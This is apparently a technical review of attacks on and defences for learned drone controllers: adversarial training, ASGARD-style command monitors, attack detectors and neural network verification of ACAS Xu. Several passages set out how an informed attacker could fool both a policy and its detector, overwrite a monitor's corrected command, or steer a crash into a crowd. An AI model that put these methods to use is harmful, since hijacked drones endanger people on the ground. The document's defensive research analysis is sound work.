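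A less damaging diversion might never become public. The FAA told Javed that operators must report incidents that cause a serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting the drone. Under that rule, an operator wouldn't have to report that someone had diverted a drone into an empty field, even if the landing destroyed it. Javed's unnamed sources said that the Huntington Woods crash wasn't Amazon's first emergency in Michigan, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this. An operator may also blame a faulty sensor for an unexplained diversion, especially if the drone recorded only its final position estimate and not the signals used to calculate it.

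### The risk to people on the ground

A simple formula gives the expected number of people seriously harmed per flight hour:

harm per hour = crash rate × impact area × people per unit of area × chance of serious harm

The impact area is the patch of ground where the falling drone would hit a standing person. Multiplying it by the number of people per square metre gives the average number of people hit in a crash. The last factor is the share of those people who are seriously injured.

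The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any delivery drone. Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, its impact area is 10 square metres, there are 0.002 people per square metre (2,000 per square kilometre), and 30% of those it hits are seriously harmed. Then

10⁻⁴ × 10 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 6 × 10⁻⁷

or about one serious injury in 1.7 million flight hours. A fleet that made 6,000 flights a day, each lasting 15 minutes, would reach that total in about three years.

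Each crash in this example seriously harms 0.006 people on average. The five MK30 crashes, which hurt no one, are consistent with that figure, but also with a much higher one. Even if 45% of such crashes caused an injury, there would be a 5% chance that five crashes would injure no one.

The formula treats crashes as accidents that happen anywhere along the route. An attacker can choose the place, and the density then changes from an average to whatever it is at the chosen spot. In a crowd with one person per square metre, the expected harm per crash is

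10 × 1 × 0.3 = 3 people

which is 500 times as high as before. The whole increase comes from the density, which rises from 0.002 to 1, so the factor of 500 doesn't depend on the impact area or the chance of serious harm as long as both stay the same. In a real crowd they might not. Some people would shield others or move out of the way, while panic could injure people whom the drone never touched.

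Rare attacks could therefore account for much of the total harm. In this example, 500 accidental crashes would seriously harm 3 people in total, as many as a single crash into the crowd. If there is one accidental crash per 10,000 flight hours, one attack that crashes a drone into such a crowd every 5 million flight hours would double the overall risk.

An attacker might not need to take the drone off its route to increase the expected harm from a crash. Suppose the drone spends 99% of its time over places with 0.001 people per square metre and 1% over a busy street with 0.1. The average density beneath it is about 0.002, so an attacker who could bring it down over the street would raise the expected harm about 50-fold compared with a crash at a random time.

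The average density also doesn't account for whether people are indoors or outdoors. If 80% of them are indoors and the roof protects them, only 0.0004 people per square metre are exposed to an accidental crash. The expected harm falls to a fifth, and the gap between an average crash and one into an outdoor crowd grows from 500-fold to 2,500-fold. Near a delivery point, the average understates exposure because customers come outside to watch. The customer in Huntington Woods was watching when the drone hit the cable, and his neighbour told Javed that on a summer night there could have been children in the yard.

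The impact area and the chance of serious harm also depend on how the drone comes down. A drone that falls vertically hits only what is directly below it, but one that descends at a shallow angle sweeps over a longer strip. If it descends at an angle γ below the horizontal, it could hit a person 1.8 metres tall anywhere along a strip about 1.8 / tan γ metres long, which is 1.8 metres at 45 degrees and about 10 metres at 10 degrees.

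Speed matters just as much. With a 5-pound package on board, the MK30 weighs about 38 kilograms. At its top speed of 73 miles per hour, its energy of motion is

½ × 38 × 32.6² ≈ 20,000 joules

which is roughly that of a 1,300-kilogram car moving at 20 kilometres per hour. If the same drone fell from its delivery height of 13 feet, it would hit the ground with about 1,500 joules. A single figure of 30% can't describe both impacts, and a crash at cruising speed could be considerably more dangerous than the two cable strikes, which happened close to the ground.

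Making drones more reliable reduces only part of this risk. If Amazon halved the rate of motor failures, fewer drones would fall by accident, but a hijacked drone with six working motors could still reach the crowd.

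## Training controllers to withstand attacks and detecting attacks in flight

Training a controller on false sensor readings and hostile disturbances might prevent a hijacking, because the controller may then keep flying sensibly when it encounters them on a delivery. A drone could also try to detect an attack in flight and respond to it. Researchers have tested both ideas on simulated drones, mostly against attackers who took no account of the defence.

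### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training turns reinforcement learning into a game for two players. The policy, with parameters θ, tries to raise the total reward J. An opponent, usually a second network with parameters ω, disturbs the drone and tries to lower it:

max over θ of [ min over ω of J(θ, ω) ]

The goal of training is to find the policy that performs best under its own most damaging disturbance, which the opponent network searches for. Training only approximates this goal, because it improves both networks a little at a time and the opponent may never find the worst disturbance.

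The limits on what the opponent can do in training determine what the policy learns to withstand. Suppose a drone has to pass a tree. It earns 100 points for arriving, loses 5 for every metre of clearance because of the detour, and scores −100 if it hits the tree. Without an opponent, the best clearance is almost zero. If the opponent can shift the drone's position estimate by up to 1 metre, the best clearance is just over 1 metre, and the drone scores about 95 whatever the opponent does. A spoofer who shifts the estimate by 2 metres can still make this drone hit the tree. Training against shifts of up to 10 metres would prevent that, but the drone would then score only about 50 on every flight, including those without an attack.

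The kind of disturbance matters as well as its size. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, let the opponent interfere with the drone's actions:

action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × opponent's action

If α is 0.1, the policy chooses to turn 10 degrees left and the opponent chooses to turn 30 degrees right, the drone turns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 degrees left. This example uses turns for simplicity. In the simulator, the actions set how strongly the destination attracts the drone and how strongly obstacles repel it. A policy trained this way learns to allow for small errors in its own actions, but a spoofer falsifies the drone's position instead.

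Later simulations showed that such training can fail badly against spoofing. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* tested several policies by giving them a constant false position. The best of the existing robust policies reached its destination in only about 20% to 24% of flights, and others almost never did. A policy with no robust training did better than all of them. A developer who trains a policy against one kind of attack therefore can't rule out making it less safe against another.

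### Switching between policies

Panda and Guo trained four robust policies, with α from 0.1 to 0.4, and found that none was best at every attack strength. The policy with α = 0.3 usually performed best when they altered its observations, but the policy with α = 0.2 did better at one intermediate strength. They therefore kept all four, along with an ordinary policy, and used an algorithm to switch between them.

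The algorithm, discounted Thompson sampling, treats choosing a policy like choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. It counts each policy's successes, S, and failures, F. At each step it draws a random number for each policy from a beta distribution, which is centred near S / (S + F) and becomes narrower as evidence accumulates. It uses the policy with the highest number. A policy with little evidence has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high number for it and tries it again.

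Before adding each new result, the algorithm multiplies all the old counts by 0.8. A result from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and all past results together never weigh more than five new ones. This lets the algorithm abandon a policy quickly when the attack changes.

The probability of a "success" in this scheme, which doesn't mean a safe flight, depends on d, the amount by which the attack shifts the policy's estimates of future reward. The policy with the smallest shift has the highest probability, and one with twice that shift has half the probability. Panda and Guo calculated these shifts in simulation by comparing the true observations with the altered ones. A drone under attack receives only the altered ones, so it would need some other way to judge which policy the attack affects least.

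In the main test, the attacker knew the policy's parameters, and the drone had to avoid four moving obstacles after training with only one. Over 100 flights, switching gave about 5% more conflict-free paths than a policy trained on altered observations, and about 10% more than a policy trained against an opponent that sometimes took over completely. The average reward was 50% higher, which Panda and Guo associate with shorter paths. They plot the numbers of conflicts but don't state totals.

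The 5% advantage is weak evidence, because if about 80 out of 100 flights are free of conflicts, chance alone often changes that count by four or five. The policy trained on altered observations also varied less in its number of conflicts from flight to flight, although its reward was lower. A delivery company might reasonably prefer it, since longer routes are easier to accept than unpredictable near-collisions.

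Panda and Guo call their method antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack, but their proof doesn't establish this. They derive a lower limit on the expected reward, show that the limit rises as the algorithm finds better policies, and conclude that the reward must rise too. But a reward can fall while staying above a rising limit. Switching among the five policies also can't improve any of them.

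They tested spoofing separately, with a position error of 0.04 to 0.06 units on a route about 13 units long. The drone stayed close to its best path, but the error was only about a thirtieth of the protective radius around the drone. If that radius were 10 metres, the error would be about 33 centimetres, whereas the PX4 autopilot in Jung's simulation accepted errors of tens of metres.

### A curriculum of stronger attacks

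*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* takes one robust policy, with α at 0.1, and trains it further on adversarial perturbations that grow in small steps. The difficulty is that a network can lose what it learned from weak attacks while it adapts to strong ones. To prevent this, the researchers monitored the temporal-difference error, which measures how well the estimates of future reward agree with what happens next:

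error = reward + γ × value of next situation − value of current situation

Suppose the network estimates 50 points from the current situation, the drone earns 2, and the network then estimates 49 from the next. With γ close to 1, the error is about 2 + 49 − 50 = 1. If an attack makes the errors much larger or changes their pattern, the estimates no longer match what happens in flight. At each stage, training keeps the distribution of errors close to that of the previous stage. The extra training took 2.35 hours on one workstation and adds no computation in flight.

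Under a constant false position, the resulting policy reached its destination in 99% to 100% of flights, compared with 20% to 24% for the best earlier robust policy. These figures count every flight that arrived within 500 steps, even if the drone came too close to something on the way. In a separate comparison with eight moving obstacles, a graph shows that the policy had fewer conflicts than the one it started from.

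They also simulated a subtler spoofer that acts only near obstacles. It gradually shifts the drone's estimated position away from the nearest obstacle, by up to 8 metres, so the drone appears to have more room than it does. Most policies still reached their destinations. The new policy's median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative's, and the policy had the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance. They interpret the small gap as a more accurate picture of the danger, but the policy can't correct the position it receives. More likely, it kept further from obstacles, where this spoofer is weaker, or passed them sooner.

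The policy had never trained on false satellite positions, so these results suggest that resistance to one kind of attack can carry over to another. Two details of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The researchers saved versions of the policy at several attack strengths and chose one based on how well it avoided obstacles. They support that choice with a comparison under a spoofing attack, so spoofing seems to have influenced which version they chose, though not how it was trained. They also leave repeating the training from different random starting points to future work, so part of the advantage may come from one lucky run.

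### Correcting tampered commands

An attacker who has broken into the drone's software can overwrite the policy's commands in memory before the motors carry them out, even when the observations and the policy's response to them are correct. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) propose placing a small neural network, called a monitor, between the policy and the motors. At every step the monitor reads the command and outputs its own, which should match the policy's original command even if an attacker has changed it.

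The monitor needs evidence of tampering. During training, a "teacher" network receives information that no real drone would have, including which command is under attack and how much the attack has changed it. The teacher condenses this into 15 numbers. A "student" network then learns to produce the same numbers from the last 80 time steps of the drone's motion and commands. For example, if the drone keeps leaning right although the policy has commanded level flight, the student can infer that something is altering the roll command.

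ARMOR, an earlier system that Pattabiraman helped develop, uses the same kind of training against spoofed sensors. Its teacher receives information about the spoofing that its student does not. ARMOR changes how the policy responds to its observations but has no monitor to check the commands afterwards.

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested both systems and an ordinary learned controller on a simulated quadcopter. Each cell of the table gives the share of missions completed, then the share that ended in a crash. The remaining missions neither finished nor crashed, for example because time ran out.

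| Tampered command | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18%, 69% | 25%, 57% | 95%, 0% |
| Roll | 19%, 80% | 23%, 75% | 94%, 0% |
| Thrust | 61%, 3% | 68%, 0% | 97%, 0% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64%, 35% | 85%, 14% | 94%, 0% |
| All four | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 67%, 10% |

ARMOR's low figures don't show that it is a poor defence against spoofing, because this experiment didn't tamper with the sensors. The test that altered all four commands, which the paper describes as the worst case, used smaller changes than the separate tests of pitch, thrust and gain. Larger changes to all four could lower ASGARD's 67%. The drone's average drift during each attack, which the paper also reports, is a poor guide to safety, because the ordinary controller drifted only 0.36 metres on average in the combined attack but crashed every time.

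ASGARD also gave some protection against tampering it hadn't trained on. After training only on tampering with pitch, it completed an average of 77% of missions when the attacker altered one of the other three commands, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training only on tampering with gain, ASGARD averaged 74% and ARMOR 31%. But this version of ASGARD completed only 44% of missions when the attacker altered pitch, about half the figure for the version trained on tampering with every command.

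No real aircraft flew in these tests, and Salehi and Pattabiraman leave the transfer from simulation to real drones as an open problem. Gusts, worn propellers and shifting parcels can each make a real quadcopter move differently from what the policy commanded, and the monitor might flag the difference as tampering.

### Detecting an attack and responding to it

ASGARD corrects commands without raising an alarm. An alarm could be more useful in some cases, since it lets the drone abandon a delivery and its operator warn others. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) was an early attempt at such an alarm for a learned drone controller.

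Their simulated drone flew between columns using a depth image and the direction and distance of its goal. The attack used the policy's parameters to alter the depth image for five steps at a time. According to the paper's summary, it cut the rate of completed courses from 97% to 35%. But the 97% came from flights with a hand-written aid that pushed the drone away from obstacles, and the researchers switched this aid off for the attacked flights. Without the aid or an attack, the drone completed 80% of courses. The attack alone therefore reduced the rate from 80% to 35%, a drop of more than half.

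The attack had its greatest effect at close range, when the drone was about to turn sharply. It typically changed the turn rate by about 25 degrees per second at 3 metres from an obstacle, and by as much as 63 degrees per second at 1.5 metres. It had no effect at 1 metre, apparently because the obstacle filled the image.

The detectors look for changes in how much each input influences the policy's actions. A method called SHAP divides each action into contributions from the inputs. If the depth image contributes 20 degrees per second to a right turn and the direction of the goal contributes 5 to a left turn, the drone turns right at 15. In a normal flight, the edges of obstacles have a large influence. An attack can shift that influence to parts of the image that contain nothing important.

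One detector examined the contribution of every pixel. It classified 80% of test cases correctly but needed at least 13 seconds for each step, long enough for a delivery drone to fly several hundred metres. The other tracked only 48 values from inside the network over ten steps. It was right about 90% of the time and took 0.02 seconds.

Hickling and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, but it can be roughly estimated from the accuracy. If half the test cases were attacks and the detector made both kinds of error equally often, it raised a false alarm in about 10% of normal cases. At about 13 decisions a second, that is more than one false alarm per second, or over 1,000 in a 15-minute flight. To average one false alarm in 100 such flights, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below one in a million decisions.

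A drone could wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. This would filter out isolated false alarms, but each of this detector's decisions shares nine of its ten steps with the previous one, so its errors probably come in clusters. Waiting also gives the attack more time to work.

More recent detectors have lower false-alarm rates. PercepGuard's was 0.7% in the umbrella tests by Xie and colleagues, which is still too high if the drone has to land after every alarm. VOGUES did much worse when people carried ordinary umbrellas. According to *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, gradual satellite spoofing that matches the drone's expected motion also remains hard to detect.

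Hickling's drone does nothing in response to an alarm, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no way to recover the correct decision. A real drone could ignore the suspect sensor, switch to a fallback controller or land. The response must not depend on the data that caused the alarm, because a drone that flies home using a false position can end up in the wrong place. An attacker who only wants to stop deliveries could set off alarms on purpose, so even the response to a correct alarm needs to be safe and avoid disrupting deliveries too much.

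### Attackers who know about the defence

PercepGuard and Gleave's retrained runner both failed once an attacker adapted to them. Other defences may fail in the same way.

Hickling's attack was aimed only at the policy. An attacker who also had the detector's parameters could look for a change δ to the observation s that deceives both networks:

minimise ‖π(s + δ) − a*‖ + λ × D(s + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

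D is the detector's confidence that an attack is under way, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. Hickling and colleagues didn't run this test, but they cite work on internet traffic in which specially designed attacks deceived the same type of network over 90% of the time. They also suspect that their image-based detector missed attacks that barely changed the drone's decision. Such attacks can still help a hijacker because small errors add up.

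Switching between policies makes an attacker's task harder because the attacker can't be sure which policy is active. But the guarantee for the switching algorithm assumes that the attack stays the same for long periods. An informed attacker could change the attack every few steps, so that the algorithm keeps choosing policies suited to the previous one. Panda and Guo suggest that an attacker could copy the policy by recording ADS-B broadcasts and training a network to imitate the drone's behaviour. US delivery drones generally can't broadcast ADS-B, so an attacker there would have to track them by other means.

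The curriculum-trained policy was tested against spoofing that followed a fixed rule. Neither test searched for the false positions that would harm this particular policy most, as Jung and colleagues did for an unprotected one. The curriculum-trained policy's 99% to 100% success rate may therefore drop sharply against an informed attacker.

ASGARD has a more basic weakness. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker can overwrite commands but not the networks, which they place in read-only memory. But the monitor's corrected command is also new at every step, so it must spend some time in writable memory before the motors receive it. An attacker who knows about the monitor would try to overwrite that command instead. The researchers say only that the monitor shortens the time available for tampering, not that it prevents it. They tested "stealthy" attacks using changes that grew gradually,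 not changes designed to mislead the monitor.

A simpler design would run the policy again just before the motors need the command and use the new result. The monitor already receives the same 15 numbers as the policy, so this should be possible without training the monitor to recognise tampering. The paper doesn't compare ASGARD with this design, which would be open to the same late overwriting.

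### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Certified robustness avoids the need to guess the next attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof about every disturbance up to a stated size, including those that no one has thought of. For one decision, it might guarantee

‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖ ≤ L × ε for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is an upper limit on the policy's sensitivity. If L is 4 degrees of turn per metre and the position error is at most half a metre, an attack can change the turn by at most 2 degrees. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the policy, the certificate and the method of proof. It doesn't cover larger errors or establish that the original turn was safe.

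A certificate for one decision also doesn't limit where the drone ends up. Let e be the drone's distance from the path it would have flown without an attack, and suppose that each step multiplies the existing deviation by a and adds at most 5 centimetres:

new e ≤ a × old e + 0.05

If a is 0.9, the controller corrects a tenth of the deviation at every step, and the total deviation never exceeds 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 metres, however long the flight. If a is 1.02, the existing deviation grows by 2% at every step, and the limit on the total rises from about 0.5 metres after 10 steps to 16 metres after 100 and 129 metres after 200. The same guarantee for each decision can therefore be useful for a short landing but worthless for a delivery route. A certificate for a whole flight has to include the aircraft's motion and state how many steps it covers.

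*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* guarantees a limit on how much the policy's average reward under a new attack can differ from its average in training. The limit grows as the pattern of temporal-difference errors under the attack moves further from the pattern in the last stage of training. If the two patterns are similar, the policy should lose little reward.

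This is weaker than a guarantee against every disturbance of a given size. Nobody knows in advance what pattern a new attack will cause, and an informed attacker would look for an unfamiliar one. The limit still holds for such a pattern, but it may be too loose to be useful. It also applies only to an average over flights, so it can't rule out a collision on any one of them.

The proof also assumes that the reward estimates change smoothly, with a known limit on their sensitivity. The researchers checked this by comparing pairs of nearby situations and found a sensitivity of about 6.0 for the robust network, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. Sampling can only show that the robust network's sensitivity is at least 6.0, because a steeper region may lie between the samples, and an attacker would have reason to look for it.

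## Proving properties of a learned controller

Testing a network on samples can miss the one input where it goes wrong. Verification is a calculation that covers every input in a chosen region. It tries to prove a statement of the form

for every x in X, π(x) is in Y

where X is the region of inputs, such as every intruder position within 2 kilometres, and Y is the set of permitted outputs, such as any left turn. Certified robustness is the special case in which X surrounds one observation and Y contains only outputs close to the original one. A verification tool may find a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It may also give up without an answer.

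### A proof by interval bounds

Take a tiny network that steers a drone back to its route. The input x is how many metres the drone is to the right of the route, and the output y is how fast it moves back to the left, in metres per second:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each "max" is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the drone is up to 1 metre off its route, y equals x. Beyond that, y stays at 1.

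Suppose x can be anywhere from 0 to 2. The simplest verification method calculates a range for each ReLU separately. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that the drone never moves left faster than 3 metres per second.

The true maximum of y is 1, but the same bounds can't prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The upper bound is 2 because it combines the first ReLU's value at x = 2 with the second's value at x = 0, and the drone can't be in both places at once. Splitting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds.

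| x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

None of the pieces allows y to exceed 1.5, so the proof now succeeds.

A tool can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU outputs its input or zero. When x is above 1, both ReLUs output their inputs, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1 exactly. This removes the looseness, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical tool has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

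### The first proofs for ACAS Xu

Researchers developed many of these tools on neural network versions of ACAS Xu, whose tables are too large for many small drones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report that the table they worked from took up over 2 gigabytes, while the networks meant to replace it took up less than 3 megabytes. The FAA sponsored research on compressing the tables into networks, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

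The replacement consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and computes a score for each advisory from the five geometric inputs. The lowest score is still the best.

Compressing the table into a network makes the system harder to check. The table has a finite number of entries, but the network also produces scores for every situation between them, and some of those scores could be wrong. For this reason, Katz and colleagues considered the usual test of 1.5 million simulated encounters insufficient.

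The Reluplex tool searches for an input that violates the property. It begins with trial values that may break the rules of some ReLUs and repairs them one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it examines that ReLU's two cases separately. Examining about a tenth of the ReLUs this way often settled the rest. If the search rules out every possible input, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, several of them on many networks. Of the 171 combinations of property and network, the property held in 130 and failed in 36, and the check ran out of time in 5. The table gives some of these results.

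| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, undecided for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Held |
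| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left turn, the advisory is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than the system needed. The failure in the last row was a real error because the network's output differed from the table's, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. Someone has to decide what each result means for safety, because the tool only checks whether the network satisfies the property it is given.

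The slowest proof for a single network took 50 hours. The same networks are still a standard test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which has 186 combinations of property and network and allows 116 seconds for each. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that monitoring didn't fully guarantee their results.

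### From one decision to a whole encounter

A network can turn the drone whenever an intruder is directly ahead and still cause a collision, because the turn may come too late or the next advisory may reverse it. To rule out a collision, verification has to include the motion of both aircraft. It starts from R₀, the set of all possible starting situations, and calculates which situations can follow at each step:

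Rₜ₊₁ = all values of f(s, π(s)) for s in Rₜ

Here f again stands for the physics. The sets of states the drone could be in at each step are called reachable sets. If none of them contains a collision, the drone is safe for the number of steps calculated.

Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so most tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. This way no collision is missed, but the excess grows with each step. Suppose the small steering network acts every half second, so the new x is x − 0.5 × y.

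| Time | True range of x | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 2 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 to 1.5 m | −1 to 2.5 m |
| 1 s | 0 to 1 m | −2.25 to 3.25 m |

If there is a wall 3 metres to the right of the route, the interval method can't rule out a crash after one second, even though the drone is moving away from the wall. The method combines the largest x with the most negative y, which never occur together. Better tools avoid some of this error by expressing later positions as functions of the starting position, which preserves the connection between x and y over several steps.

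### Collisions in the compressed prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

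The researchers worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier situations in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision, then repeated the step. If this led back to a situation with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the system's maximum range, they had found a complete path to a collision. If they ran out of earlier situations before reaching that distance, the system was safe.

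To make the number of situations finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They could then run the networks on every rounded input, so this method works for a network of any size or type as long as it has few inputs.

The method found collisions in less than a minute, and the collisions still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the intruder, causing a collision that wouldn't have happened without the system. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

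Random testing would easily miss some of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found an average of only 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters, or about one in 21 million. At equal altitudes, the average was 17 per 1.5 million. In those collisions the drone flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998. (One sentence in the paper describes the drone as fast and the intruder as slow, but the figures show the opposite.)

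Bak and Tran took 32 minutes to prove the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That range doesn't cover delivery drones such as the MK30, whose top speed is about 107 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that the proof could be extended to continuous time, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies controllers that act without pausing between decisions.

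Another result covers speeds closer to those at which a drone might meet a helicopter. With the drone fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier method had needed 227 hours of processor time for a simpler system at those speeds. The collisions that the paper describes all involved intruders flying at least 390 feet per second (about 266 miles per hour), so they don't show that the networks fail in ordinary low-altitude traffic. The networks also come from an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to the standardised ACAS Xu tables.

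### Keeping part of the table

An engineer can keep the table for situations where the network is unreliable. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, a 2021 paper by Damour and colleagues, proposes such a hybrid. The researchers divided the possible situations into small boxes and used verification tools to check whether, throughout each box, the network chose only advisories that the table also gives there. In flight, a conventional program finds the box for the current situation. If the network passed the check for that box, the drone uses the network. Otherwise it uses a stored extract of the original table, called the safety net.

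The extract is small, from about 4 kilobytes to 1 megabyte depending on the network. But the researchers calculated it for only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder, which they considered the worst case most of the time. That left 304,000 boxes. Covering every speed and vertical situation would take about 37 billion, and their slower tool already needed at least two days for the boxes that a faster one couldn't resolve. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies the idea to HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes that give horizontal and vertical advice.

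The hybrid copies the original reliably, including any weaknesses. If a network provably gives the same advice as the ACAS Xu tables, an attacker like Bertoin's can herd a drone that uses the network just as it can herd one that uses the tables.

### Verifying drones and cameras

Tools have become much faster since Reluplex, but the systems they can handle in a closed loop remain small. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that analyses the network and the physics together. If its bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either the range of situations at some step or the cases of a single neuron, choosing the split it estimates will help most. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 standard problems.

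| Problem | Numbers describing the motion | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s | 61.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Undecided | Undecided |

CLIPPER produced a result for ten of the problems, more than any other tool. In four of those ten, including the airplane, the property appears to be false, so the times for those four measure how long the tools took to compute the reachable sets. None of the tools could determine whether the property holds for the quadrotor, the problem most like a delivery drone. The tools either failed or computed bounds that were too loose, so their results don't show that the quadrotor is unsafe.

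Fifty steps also cover only a small part of a flight. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 50 steps in five seconds and 9,000 in a 15-minute delivery. A proof about a short stretch can cover a longer flight if the drone always ends the stretch in a situation where the same proof applies again. This requires finding a set of such situations and proving that the drone always returns to it.

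Simpler models of the aircraft make proofs easier. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), six numbers describe the test drone's motion, and its controller has only 64 hidden neurons. The drone has to reach its target while avoiding two spherical obstacles. The model of its motion is linear, so doubling a command doubles its effect, which isn't true of a real drone in a steep turn or a strong gust. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) also describes the usual benchmarks as limited to small networks and fairly simple equations.

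Cameras make verification much harder, because a proof needs a description of every image the drone could receive. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) calls the full problem computationally intractable and offers a partly probabilistic guarantee instead. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the camera with a small neural network that generates the image from the position and physical conditions such as lighting. The verification tool can then cover every lighting level in a range by treating lighting as an ordinary input.

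They tested the method on a controller that uses images for emergency braking. On a greyscale version with an existing image generator, the best earlier tool left 38% of the possible situations unresolved, and the new procedure resolved them all. With their own image generator and colour images, it resolved more than 80%. A situation counts as resolved if it is either proved safe or found to contain a failure, so these percentages don't measure how safe the controller is.

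The guarantee holds for a real vehicle only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera would record. Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator on simulated images. Nothing in that training would lead it to produce an adversarial patch or a misleading sign, so a proof based on it wouldn't cover either. An engineer could add patches as another input, but the range for that input would have to include every pattern an attacker could print.

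### What a proof leaves open to a hijacker

Verification can rule out some attacks that test flights would probably miss, because a proof about every input in a region covers any backdoor trigger in that region. Such proofs are practical for a network with five inputs and much harder for one that receives images. The proof has to cover the exact version of the network installed on the drone, since rounding a network's parameters can change its behaviour.

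A proof that the drone avoids collisions doesn't rule out herding. The usual property for collision avoidance is

at every step, distance to the intruder ≥ 500 feet

and a drone that keeps its distance all the way to the attacker's chosen place satisfies it. To rule out the diversion, the engineer has to add a second property:

at every step, distance from the route ≤ D

Closed-loop tools can also check that the drone eventually reaches its goal. Bertoin's hijacked target would fail both of these additional checks. But a tool could fail to detect the hijack if its model of the intruder is too simple. Bak and Tran model an intruder that flies straight, so their method doesn't cover one that turns to follow the drone.

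Allowing the intruder to manoeuvre makes the reachable sets grow quickly. If it can accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared in any direction, it could be ½ × 5 × 10² = 250 metres from its straight-line position after 10 seconds, and 1,000 metres after 20. The tool has to consider every position in that area, and some of the allowed paths may lead to real collisions or diversions. Bak and Tran point out that an intruder faster than the drone and manoeuvring with hostile intent can make the system unsafe.

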